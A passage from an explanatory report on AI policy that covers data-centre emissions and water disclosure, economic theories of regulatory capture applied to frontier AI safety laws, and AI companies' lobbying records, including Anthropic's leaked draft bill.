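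In July 2025 the county health department gave xAI a permit for 15 turbines. Tests the city commissioned in June found no dangerous levels of the pollutants they measured, though they did not measure ozone, the main component of smog. The harm to residents' health is therefore uncertain, but xAI did install a small power station near their homes before it had a permit.

A global total of carbon emissions does not measure the local effects on water in The Dalles or air in Memphis. A cleaner grid would not help The Dalles' water supply, and the air in Memphis would not improve if xAI paid for a wind farm in another state.

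### What the companies do not disclose

Large technology companies publish environmental reports every year. For 2024, Google reported 11.5 million tonnes of emissions, 11 percent more than in 2023 and 51 percent more than in 2019. Microsoft's emissions were 23 percent above their 2020 level, although it had promised to become carbon negative by 2030. Amazon reported 68 million tonnes, up 6 percent, but its total includes delivery vans and warehouses as well as data centres. None of the three reported AI's emissions separately, so outsiders cannot work out from these reports how much AI emits.

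The totals also depend on how companies count emissions from electricity, and the rules most of them follow include two methods. The location-based method uses the average emissions of the grid that supplies the building. The market-based method lets a company subtract clean electricity it has bought under contract, including through certificates for power generated elsewhere. For example, a company can count certificates from a solar farm hundreds of miles away against the gas power its data centre uses at midnight in Virginia.

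The methods can produce very different figures. In 2024, The Guardian reported that Meta's official figure for emissions from purchased electricity in 2022 was 273 tonnes, while the location-based figure for its data centres was more than 3.8 million tonnes. The newspaper estimated that combined emissions from Google, Microsoft, Meta and Apple's own data centres between 2020 and 2022 were more than seven times what the companies officially reported.

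It would be unfair to call all of this a trick, since many companies publish both figures somewhere, and a long contract with a new wind farm can get it built. Google's data centres used 27 percent more electricity in 2024 while their reported energy emissions fell 12 percent, which the company attributed largely to new clean power. But a cheap certificate from a wind farm that was already running changes who gets the credit without cutting emissions. Readers usually can't tell from the headline total which kind the company bought.

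Per-query figures have the same weakness. Google reported 0.03 grams of CO2 for its median prompt, using the market-based method. At 0.35 kilograms of CO2 per kilowatt-hour, the prompt's 0.24 watt-hours would produce 0.084 grams, nearly three times as much. Mistral, a French developer, published a broader assessment in July 2025 that put a response of about a page at 1.14 grams. That is 38 times Google's figure, but the two companies counted different things, so it is unclear how much of the gap reflects a real difference in emissions.

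Most developers don't publish even that much. Sasha Luccioni and colleagues examined OpenRouter, a service that connects software to many AI models. They found that 84 percent of its use in May 2025 went to models with no environmental disclosure.

Companies have commercial reasons for secrecy. If a developer published its energy use, competitors could estimate the size of its models and how cheaply it runs them. A company looking for land and power also wants to keep its plans quiet, because publicity raises prices and attracts opponents. Many ask local officials to sign non-disclosure agreements. Eric Bonds, a sociologist at the University of Mary Washington, found such agreements in most of the Virginia localities he examined.

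The law seldom requires companies to publish how much energy and water their AI uses. The European Union requires operators of all but small data centres to report their energy and water use, but it publishes the results only in aggregate. Its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to record how much energy the models consume and to show that record to regulators on request, but not to publish it. At the end of 2025, no American federal law required data-centre operators to publish their electricity or water use.

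### Did talk of extinction help to hide it?

Most of this secrecy is older than the extinction warnings. The Dalles went to court in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and companies were using certificates years before that. Oil companies and chemical manufacturers also withhold information about pollution when the law allows it, and they do so without invoking superintelligence.

Talk of extinction could still have weakened the pressure for better disclosure rules. Critics can reasonably point to California, which provides the most suggestive example. In September 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, which makes frontier developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Within two weeks he vetoed AB 93, a bill that would have made data centres tell their water suppliers how much water they use.

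The governor gave a different reason, however, saying he was reluctant to impose rigid reporting requirements without understanding the effect on businesses and consumers. Industry often raises this objection, and he would probably have heard it even if nobody had ever warned about extinction. The legislature had also passed both bills in the same session, so working on catastrophic risk did not stop its members from addressing water use.

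The news coverage is better evidence for the critics, because the environment hardly featured in the articles that Allaham and colleagues counted. Those articles appeared between 2022 and 2024, when companies were planning many of today's data centres, and more scrutiny then might have led to better conditions on water and power. But most people had little reason to pay attention until a developer applied to build near them or their electricity bill went up, and for many that did not happen until 2025.

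### The promise that AI will repay its costs

A better argument comes from *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), a position paper for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch. It argues that talk of superintelligence makes present environmental harm, such as emissions from data centres, look negligible. Such talk assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with general abilities like a person's, will certainly arrive. In the optimistic version, companies promise that AGI will then solve humanity's other problems. It might, for instance, make fusion power commercially viable, after which the electricity used to build AGI would hardly matter. In the pessimistic version, AGI threatens to kill or subjugate everyone, a danger so large that it "dwarfs the significance of all other problems".

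Loi and colleagues quote one executive who argues this way, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who conceded in 2025 that AI would need a lot of energy but said that its benefits, even for the climate alone, would "far outweigh the energy costs". They also discuss "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion", a 2025 paper in which the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse list the grand challenges that superintelligence would bring. The list includes new weapons, AI-enabled autocracy and a race for resources in space, but not environmental damage from the computing that superintelligence would require.

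The paper then considers what happens if fusion comes too late or produces too little energy, or if AI reduces energy use overall but leaves particular places short of water. More broadly, it objects to multiplying even a 1 percent chance of extinction by the number of people who might live in the future. The product will exceed any harm that affects only the present, including a company's damage to a town's water supply, however severe.

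Much of this is convincing, and Hassabis's promise is weaker than he makes it sound. Suppose that AI data centres emit 200 million tonnes of CO2 a year and that AI might eventually cut world emissions by 2 billion tonnes a year. If the chance of success is 10 percent, the expected saving is also 200 million tonnes a year, which only offsets the data centres' emissions. The balance is worse if success takes 20 years, because the CO2 accumulates in the meantime. The calculation also assumes that the saving depends on all those data centres. A program that balances an electricity grid may need very little computing power, and its benefits can't justify the energy that other companies use to generate videos.

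The IEA offers some support for the optimists. It estimates that well-documented uses of AI could save 13 exajoules of energy (some 3,600 TWh) by 2035, about 3 percent of what the world's consumers use and far more than data centres will need. But the saving depends on removing barriers such as fragmented data and a shortage of digital skills, which does not require superintelligence. The agency also estimates that economic growth from AI could raise world energy demand by 1 to 4 percent that year, which might cancel the whole saving.

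The paper leaves a gap in the case for the smokescreen claim, though, because the promise that AI will make up for its environmental harm is a reason to build quickly, while a warning of extinction is a reason to slow down or stop. Some people, including Hassabis and Altman, make both arguments, but an investor who dismisses extinction as nonsense can make the same promise. Loi and colleagues themselves classify the remarks by Hassabis and Altman as techno-optimist rhetoric, alongside a manifesto by Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who wants AI to develop faster.

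They also argue that existential risk is a convenient subject for companies because it threatens neither their business models nor their investors' returns. That is true of a company that funds some safety research and keeps building, but not of the measures that the most worried people want. If governments stopped developers from training larger models, the companies would lose revenue and need fewer data centres, so emissions would grow more slowly.

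### Opposition to data centres

If anyone meant the extinction warnings to distract the public from data centres, it didn't work. Data Center Watch, a project run by the AI security company 10a Labs, tracks local opposition. It counted $64 billion in American projects that opponents had helped to block or delay between May 2024 and March 2025, and another $98 billion in the following three months. These totals are rough, because a delay can have several causes. The IEA also describes data centres as "a highly visible flashpoint" for concerns about energy prices and the environment, and says that communities are pushing back against projects.

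Electricity prices are a large part of this opposition. In the IEA's view, data centres can raise prices where supply is tight, because somebody has to pay for new power stations and cables. Where there is spare capacity, they can lower prices by spreading fixed costs over more sales. Regulators decide how much of the cost falls on households. Residents may also object to a data centre because of noise, water use or the climate, and a count of blocked projects doesn't show which of these reasons mattered.

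People can worry about both extinction and the environment, as the environmentalist Bill McKibben's signature on the 2023 extinction statement suggests. In spring 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez put both concerns into one bill, the AI Data Center Moratorium Act.

According to Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem*, the bill would ban building data centres across the United States until Congress passes legislation that ensures AI is "safe and effective", shares out its economic gains and stops it from raising electricity or utility prices. The bill would also impose broad export controls to keep AI development from moving to countries with weaker rules. Its sponsors presented it as a "reasonable pause" in AI development "to ensure the safety of humanity".

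The bill has serious problems as legislation. It never defines "safe" or "effective", so nobody could tell when the ban should end. Transformer quotes Nat Purser's description of it as a "progressive policy grab bag" that applies one unwieldy solution to many distinct problems, and criticises it for not setting out how to reach an international treaty. The bill had almost no chance of becoming law, but it is still good evidence about how politicians combine these issues, since a halt to every new data centre is about the worst outcome a company could get from using existential risk as a distraction.

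The two sponsors gave different reasons for it. Sanders talked at length about existential risk. Ocasio-Cortez also used the word "existential", but for problems such as deepfakes, immigration enforcement and electricity costs. Transformer, which sympathises with people worried about catastrophic risk, feared that their cause would lose out in this alliance. It cited Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy and argues that environmental and labour groups have bigger lobbies and more voters behind them. He expects those groups to prevail over safety advocates when the alliance has to choose between its aims.

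## How could safety rules protect large AI companies from competitors?

A company can gain from a rule that costs it money if the rule hurts its competitors more. Economists explained several ways this can happen decades before anyone proposed licensing AI models. Critics of frontier developers tend to call all of them regulatory capture, but a self-serving safety law would look different under each theory.

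### Keeping newcomers out

In the classic account, *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire their own regulation and benefit from it. An industry with enough political power could ask the government for cash, but new companies would then enter to claim a share, so the existing companies prefer a rule that keeps newcomers out. Stigler gave the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. He also found that in the early 1930s, American states set stricter weight limits on trucks where railways ran mostly short routes, the routes on which trucks competed with them most.

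The equivalent in AI would be a licence that a developer needs before it trains or releases a model. Officials would have a reason to refuse newcomers, because people would blame them if a model they had approved caused a disaster but not if a start-up never opened. A mandatory test could have the same effect if officials could block any model that failed it.

Stigler's general rule is too strong, and an anniversary essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among his article's weaknesses. The economist Sam Peltzman defends a milder version, summarised in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), that a rule can do good overall and still reduce competition. Large drug companies can pay for the trials that American regulators demand much more easily than small companies can, and the banking reforms of 2010 led many small banks to close. This version fits AI better,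 since a safety test might both prevent a catastrophe and entrench the companies that can afford it.

Stigler also noticed that politics tends to favour small companies within an industry. When the American government limited oil imports in 1959, it gave the smallest refineries import quotas equal to 11.4 percent of the oil they processed, and the largest only 3.8 percent. An AI law that exempts small developers is therefore compatible with his theory, because legislators often favour small companies even in laws that large ones wanted.

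### Raising rivals' costs

A company can hold its competitors back even without a licensing office. In *Raising Rivals' Costs*, Salop and Scheffman (1983) compared two ways to do this. A company that sells below cost to ruin its rivals loses money immediately and may never recover it. A company that raises its rivals' costs makes them produce less, so it can immediately charge more or sell more. Salop and Scheffman's examples of raising rivals' costs include product standards and other government regulations. They wrote that a compulsory standard may shut rivals out "while being virtually costless" to the company that wanted it.

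Suppose a testing rule costs small developers $3 per customer and the market leader 50 cents. If the small developers cut back and the market price rises by $2, the leader earns $1.50 more per customer. In Salop and Scheffman's model, the leader is sure to profit if the price it can charge for its existing output rises by more than its own average cost. That is most likely when customers have no alternative. If they can switch to a free model that the rule doesn't cover, the price will hardly rise and the rule will just cost the leader money.

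An annual audit, by contrast, costs about the same whether a developer has a thousand customers or a hundred million. It doesn't make the next customer more expensive to serve, so it helps the leading company mainly by driving competitors out or discouraging them from starting. *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* (Hviid and Olczak, 2016) shows that raising fixed costs across the market can be profitable for the leader in many models of markets with few sellers, even if its own fixed costs rise by as much as its rivals' or more. A company could therefore benefit from mandatory audits even if, as its executives may point out, it would pay the most for them.

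### Bootleggers and Baptists

In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Bruce Yandle tried to explain why costly regulations survive. He was then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, and had been surprised to find that some companies feared losing the rules that burdened them. His example was laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because they could sell illegal alcohol while the bars were shut. Regulators liked the laws because they were easy to administer. Yandle thought officials like uniform rules in general because they are simple to enforce and have "a false ring of fairness".

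In AI, the Baptists would be people who fear a catastrophe, and the bootleggers would be developers who expect a safety law to remove competitors. The coalition behind California's SB 53 looks a little like this. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, lists AI safety groups, labour organisations and Anthropic among the bill's supporters. But two business groups opposed the bill, and three more opposed it unless it was amended. One of those three was the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta. This opposition suggests that most lobbyists for big technology companies did not expect the bill to benefit those companies.

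The comparison also has a flaw. Bootleggers gained because the Sunday law closed the bars and left their own businesses alone. A law that applies only to the largest developers would restrict Anthropic and OpenAI, which puts the smaller companies outside the law in the bootleggers' position. The theory, which Yandle later called "crude" in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, also explains how a law wins support, not whether it is justified. Some supporters can profit from a law even if the concerns behind it are valid.

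### What a $5 million rule costs

Suppose complying with a safety law costs every developer $5 million a year. The table shows that cost as a share of revenue, first with no exemption and then with one for companies that earn $500 million or less.

| Annual revenue | Everyone pays | Small companies exempt |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 10% | 0 |
| $499 million | 1% | 0 |
| $501 million | 1% | 1% |
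| $5 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| $50 billion | 0.01% | 0.01% |

Without an exemption, the smallest company spends a thousand times as large a share of its revenue on compliance as the largest does. The exemption spares the smallest companies, but a company just above the threshold still spends a hundred times the largest company's share.

It also creates a jump at the threshold. If the company with $499 million in revenue keeps 10 percent of it as profit, it makes $49.9 million. Once it crosses the threshold, it owes $5 million, and its revenue has to reach about $549 million before its profit recovers. A slow-growing company might hold back sales or sell itself to a larger developer that already complies. Companies have responded to a similar threshold in France, where many labour rules begin at 50 employees and an unusual number of firms have 49. Successful AI developers may grow too fast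 for the jump to affect their decisions. Anthropic's revenue grew more than sevenfold in the first eight months or so of 2026, and at that pace a company would get from $499 million to $549 million in under two weeks.

The $5 million is an assumption, and the true figure could be much lower or higher. A 2021 study for the European Commission estimated that a company without a quality-management system would spend between €193,000 and €330,000 to set one up for high-risk AI, and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. That forecast was for products such as hiring software, and the largest models need different and probably costlier work. The California legislature noted in SB 53 that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily. Because they had already done some of the work, the extra cost to them may be small, which is the situation Salop and Scheffman warned about.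 The competitor most likely to suffer is another large company that has spent less on safety.

### Who the laws cover

Three American states have passed very similar laws on catastrophic risk from frontier models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois law, SB 315, as closely following the definitions and thresholds in California and New York. The EU's AI Act sets its coverage threshold differently. (The American laws count all the computing operations in a model's training, including later fine-tuning.)

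| Law | Computing threshold | Revenue threshold for full duties | Main duties | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Above 10²⁶ operations | Above $500 million | Publish a safety framework and risk assessments; report serious incidents within 15 days | $1 million |
| New York, RAISE Act | Same | Same | Similar, but report within 72 hours, register and pay a share of the regulator's costs | $1 million, then $3 million |
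| Illinois, SB 315 | Same | Same | Similar, plus an annual independent audit | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU, AI Act | Above 10²⁵ operations | None | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's and Illinois's take effect in January 2027. Of the three, only Illinois requires audits, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports will start a year after its law takes effect. California's bill also required an audit, but legislators dropped that requirement to satisfy opponents and, at the same time, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.

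The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* names Anthropic and OpenAI among the companies that the Illinois law covers. Google, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX have the revenue, and almost certainly the computing power, to fall under all three state laws. The EU's threshold is ten times lower and has no exemption for low revenue, so it covers smaller companies, probably including Mistral, which is much smaller than its American competitors. Safety rules for the largest models are therefore more likely to protect incumbents in Europe than in the American states, if they do so at all.

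The state laws are unlikely to stop anyone from starting an AI company. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 69 million hours on an Nvidia H100 chip, at a typical rate of 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. At $2 an hour, it would cost roughly $140 million, and a company with that much to spend can usually afford legal help. The laws are also too mild to constrain the leading companies much. At its August 2026 revenue, Anthropic would take in enough to pay a $1 million fine in about eight minutes.

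### "A DMV for AI"

David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that Sacks also blamed the company for a wave of state laws that was hurting start-ups. The argument resumed in August 2026, after the investor Gavin Baker said on a podcast Sacks co-hosts that people he trusted had heard Dario Amodei suggest Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic called this "complete and utter nonsense".

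In a post on X, Amodei rejected the idea that the only options are regulation that concentrates power and no regulation. He wrote that Anthropic tries hard to make proposals that slow down frontier companies "while *advantaging* smaller competitors". His examples were SB 53's revenue threshold and federal testing that would be stricter for the most capable models. He also argued that AI concentrates power because of the computing it needs, regardless of the law.

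Sacks replied that Amodei wanted "a DMV for AI", referring to the state offices that license American drivers and are notorious for their queues. According to *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026), Sacks predicted that models would wait in long queues for approval while Chinese developers carried on.

The state laws don't make developers wait for approval before they release a model. The text of SB 53, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lets a developer publish its transparency report on the day of release. New York comes closest to a licensing system. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* forbids a large frontier developer to operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the regulator's costs. But the Act lists only the company's names, addresses,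 main owners and contacts as information for this statement, so filing it is a form of registration, not a safety test. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* adds that the regulator can write further rules. A stricter system could therefore develop later, and Stigler would expect the companies that fund the regulator to try to influence those rules.

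Sacks has a better case against what Amodei wants from the federal government. In a June essay, Amodei called for federal power to block frontier models that fail independent safety tests. Eric Miller, a regulatory adviser, attacks the essay's proposals in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), arguing that only rich companies could afford the testing and that a "ten-person start-up" could not cope with complex compliance rules. He is right that a power to block models gives the government some control over who enters the market. But his start-up is a poor example, because the rules Amodei describes would mostly apply to companies able to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model.

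Amodei was not quite right either when he said that SB 53 and its vetoed predecessor "completely exempt" companies below a certain revenue or training cost. Under SB 53, a developer that crosses the computing threshold but earns less than $500 million still has to publish a basic report on each new frontier model and tell the state about serious incidents. This burden is light, since the report covers matters such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, which most developers publish anyway. In New York, the fines apply only to large developers.

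A bigger problem for Amodei is that a challenger loses the exemption when it becomes a serious threat. If government testing delayed each leading model by two months, the best open-weight models might close half of their four-month gap. But a challenger that reached the frontier would have to go through testing too, probably with fewer safety staff and less experience of the tests. Amodei also said he supports Demis Hassabis's ideas for a body like FINRA, the American brokerage industry's own regulator. If leading developers helped to run such a body, they could influence the tests that their next competitor had to pass. Whether testing protects them would then depend on who designs and pays for the tests, which a revenue threshold does not determine.

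Kahn agrees with Amodei on the principle. He notes that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food-safety rules, although chains probably find it easier to comply. This shows that regulation and competition can coexist, but the world may have room for only a few frontier AI developers, so losing one would matter much more than losing a restaurant.

*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks would rather rely on product liability than on an approval system. Liability rules don't make companies wait for approval, but they too can favour large companies. A big developer can survive a court judgment that would bankrupt a small one, and a cautious customer may refuse to sign with a start-up that has no insurance.

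### When thresholds go out of date

A fixed number of operations gets cheaper to perform every year. If the price of computing halves every two years, the $140 million training run will cost $35 million after four. Developers also keep using more computing power. A developer that starts at a tenth of the computing threshold and quadruples the computing power of its training runs each year will cross it in about 20 months. A law written for a few very large companies could therefore come to cover many ordinary ones, and only the revenue threshold would spare them the heavier duties. SB 53 doesn't adjust the revenue threshold for inflation.

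Thresholds can also miss companies that should be covered. A developer can produce a dangerous model with fewer operations by using better training methods or by distillation, which means training the model on a stronger one's outputs. California's legislators say in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation, so small developers can't count on staying exempt.

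Revenue is an imperfect guide to a company's resources. Safe Superintelligence, founded by former OpenAI scientist Ilya Sutskever, raised billions of dollars before it had a product. Such a company could train a frontier model and avoid most of SB 53's duties because its revenue is low. New York originally classified developers as large based on their computing, but Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the state switched to California's revenue test. This change helps well-funded newcomers, so it is hard to explain as protection for incumbents.

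California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year from 2027, but it can only recommend changes. An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general update the definition of a covered developer, but legislators removed that power along with the audits. This gives developers some certainty, though the thresholds may stay in place long after they stop making sense.

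### How rules reach exempt companies

Most AI start-ups build products on other companies' models rather than training frontier models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) confirms that companies which only use, host or build on models are not frontier developers under New York's law. A start-up that modifies a very large open-weight model is probably not a frontier developer under New York's or California's law either, though this case is less clear. Both laws count the original training as well as later changes when determining whether a model is a frontier model, but they define a frontier developer by the computing that the company itself has used or intends to use.

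An exempt company can still pay indirectly, since its supplier may raise prices to cover the cost of compliance. The increase is usually trivial. If a developer with $50 billion in revenue passes on its whole $5 million compliance cost, a start-up that spends $1 million a year on the developer's models will pay an extra $100.

Large customers can do more damage if they decide that small suppliers are a legal risk. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied more than 27,000 websites after the EU began enforcing its privacy law, the GDPR, in May 2018. Within a week, the sites had cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15 percent for European visitors. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17 percent, and Google and Facebook gained share. Most of the change had faded by the end of the year, but it lasted in advertising,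 which regulators were watching most closely. An AI law could have a similar effect if hospitals or banks demanded the audit reports that only large developers have to commission.

Rules that delay or withdraw a model can also hurt small companies that depend on it. In June 2026, the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5. The order applied to only one developer, but it worried British officials enough that they began to study what losing access to American models would cost the country's businesses. A start-up can reduce this risk by using several suppliers or by running an open-weight model itself, as long as the rules leave such a model available.

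## What have AI companies asked governments for?

The effect of a safety law on competition depends on its wording, and AI companies spend a lot of money trying to influence it. Their requests are a good test of the claim that they use fear of extinction to win favourable rules, because the two common versions of that claim imply different behaviour.

If a company uses fear to keep rivals out, it should ask for strict rules, such as licences or approval before release, that bind any company that might catch up with it. It should also keep asking for them once legislators are considering an actual bill. If it uses fear to avoid oversight, it should praise regulation in general and then try to weaken, delay or replace the bills that might pass.

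A company that believed its own warnings would support binding rules even if they cost it money. But it might still oppose a badly written bill, so one letter to a legislature proves little. A pattern over several years is better evidence, and so are documents the company expected to stay private.

### Licences in Washington, exemptions in Brussels

In May 2023, two weeks before the extinction statement, Sam Altman asked a US Senate subcommittee for a new federal agency that would license AI models above a certain level of capability. The agency could take away the licence of a company that broke its safety rules, and independent auditors would check the models. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, also proposed licences that month. An IBM executive who testified beside Altman argued against a new agency.

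This is the best evidence that leading companies wanted to keep rivals out. OpenAI had the most capable model, Microsoft had a large stake in its success, and a licence is the barrier that George Stigler's theory predicts they would want. OpenAI said that start-ups and open-source projects below a high capability threshold should be exempt, but the exemption would not have helped a challenger that caught up with OpenAI.

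OpenAI had already taken a different position in the European Union, where some legislators wanted the draft AI Act's rules for "high-risk" uses to cover general-purpose models too. In a paper sent to the European Commission in September 2022, OpenAI objected that GPT-3, then its main language model, was "not a high-risk system" by itself, although customers could put it to high-risk uses. Time magazine obtained the paper through a freedom-of-information request and reported on it in June 2023. The version of the Act that the European Parliament approved that month gave general-purpose models a separate and lighter set of duties.

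OpenAI's argument was reasonable, since the same model may suggest recipes and rank job applicants, but it also served the company's interests. If only the use counts as high-risk, most of the duties fall on whoever builds the hiring tool, often a smaller company than the one that made the model. OpenAI could therefore escape some oversight and leave the paperwork to smaller companies, even without a licence requirement. It didn't need fear of extinction to do so, because it sent the paper before ChatGPT came out and eight months before Altman's testimony.

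Altman was wary of the Act in public too. About a week after the Senate hearing, he told reporters in London that OpenAI would try to comply but might stop operating in the EU if it couldn't. He withdrew the threat within days.

### California's SB 1047

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a much tougher bill than SB 53, which became law a year later. SB 1047 mainly covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. The state's attorney general could have sued those who broke the rules.

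OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. OpenAI said that the federal government should handle such risks and that the bill would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Meta feared that developers would stop releasing open-weight models if they could be held liable for what other people did with them. Elon Musk supported the bill, although it would have covered his own AI company.

Anthropic took a position in between. In July 2024 it asked legislators to remove the state's power to penalise a developer before any harm had happened, and to drop a planned state agency for frontier models. The legislators made many of the changes it wanted. In August, Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", though he said he was not certain. Newsom vetoed the bill in September, partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models.

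Three of the big developers fought hard against SB 1047, the strictest safety law on offer. That fits a wish to avoid oversight much better than a wish to keep rivals out. It doesn't fully rule out the second motive, because SB 1047 exempted most newcomers and so would have been a poor barrier.

Anthropic's role is harder to judge. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up*, published in early 2026, accuses the company of watering down bills. Amodei counts his work on a substitute for SB 1047 as part of his record of seeking regulation. Both descriptions are fair. Anthropic weakened the bill but then, unlike OpenAI, Google and Meta, said something in its favour.

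### From licences to pre-emption

In May 2025, two years after he had asked the Senate for licences, Altman told senators that it would be "disastrous" to make companies get government approval before releasing a model. Politics had changed, since President Trump had made beating China in AI a priority. But OpenAI's lead had also shrunk, which would have made barriers to entry more useful to it. Its change of position is therefore hard to reconcile with a plan to keep rivals out.

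By March 2025, OpenAI was asking the White House to shield developers from state AI laws through pre-emption, in which a national law overrides state ones. It also asked the White House to let developers train models on copyrighted work. OpenAI mainly argued that China might otherwise win the AI race, and hardly mentioned extinction.

Two months later the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were pushing for the ban. Amodei opposed it in the New York Times, calling it "far too blunt an instrument", and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court instead.

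A company that wants to burden its competitors would be unlikely to ask for pre-emption, because fifty different sets of state rules are hardest on small companies and one national rule would help them most. Whether pre-emption amounts to avoiding oversight depends on what replaces the state laws, and the ban of 2025 would not have replaced them.

The Great American AI Act, a June 2026 House draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years in return for federal oversight. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the 269-page draft required audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. Unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats quickly attacked it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of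 state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group also thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill drawn from that draft, according to Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026). Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists the bill's main requirements as risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers.

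### Anthropic's proposal of June 2026

Until 2026, Anthropic mostly asked for transparency laws. The newsletter Transformer called this far too timid for a company that expected dangerously powerful AI within one or two years. It noted that nearly three years had passed between the release of ChatGPT and the passage of SB 53, a fairly light law, and argued that Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, was gambling if he expected Congress to pass binding rules in less than a year. It also warned that such mild requests made it easy to dismiss him as "just another tech CEO crying wolf to shape regulation in his favor".

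Amodei asked for much more in June. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares frontier models to aircraft, which the US Federal Aviation Administration can ground until they pass its tests. It proposes mandatory testing of models above a computing threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. A government agency, or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects, would run the tests. The government could then block a model that posed unacceptable risks, subject to safeguards against political favouritism.

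He wrote that he had not asked for this earlier because nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 exactly what form the dangers would take, so a detailed law might have created pointless paperwork and missed the most important risks. That explanation is plausible, but a company that wanted to delay binding rules for as long as possible could give the same one.

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* described the ideas as far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering, and predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance. The proposal was the strictest request from a leading developer since Altman's licences. It might well have come from a company that wanted to exclude competitors or from one that was afraid of its own technology. One way to tell which is to see whether the company keeps the strict parts when it writes the ideas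 into a bill.

### The leaked bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the bill's terms, which the table compares with Amodei's June proposal.

| | June proposal | October draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests the models | A government agency, or private bodies that it authorises and inspects | Private evaluators that register with the Commerce Department |
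| When the government may block a model | When it presents "unacceptable risks" in any of four areas | When it poses a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| Which dangers count | Cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, automated AI research | Cyberattacks, biological weapons, a model escaping its developer's control |
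| Who decides | The government, in light of outside testing | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks it to |

The developer could pay its own evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent danger would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours. No other agency or official could suspend a model. The bill would also override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not those on child safety or civil rights.

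Under the draft, if an evaluator finds that a new model gives real help to someone trying to make a pathogen, it reports this to the Commerce Department, which prepares its own case and takes it to a judge. Hashim (2026) notes in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator, and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. The department would also have to show that the danger was imminent, which could be very difficult because a model might be available for months before a terrorist tried to use it.

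This is nearly the reverse of the aircraft analogy. An aircraft manufacturer has to show that its plane is safe before it can carry passengers, but here the government would have to show that the model was dangerous.

### Weaker than the bill already in Congress

Hashim, who edits Transformer, found Anthropic's draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Both would require outside evaluators, but FRONTIER would set standards for them and license them, whereas Anthropic's draft would let them certify themselves. Charlie Bullock, of the research group LawAI, predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

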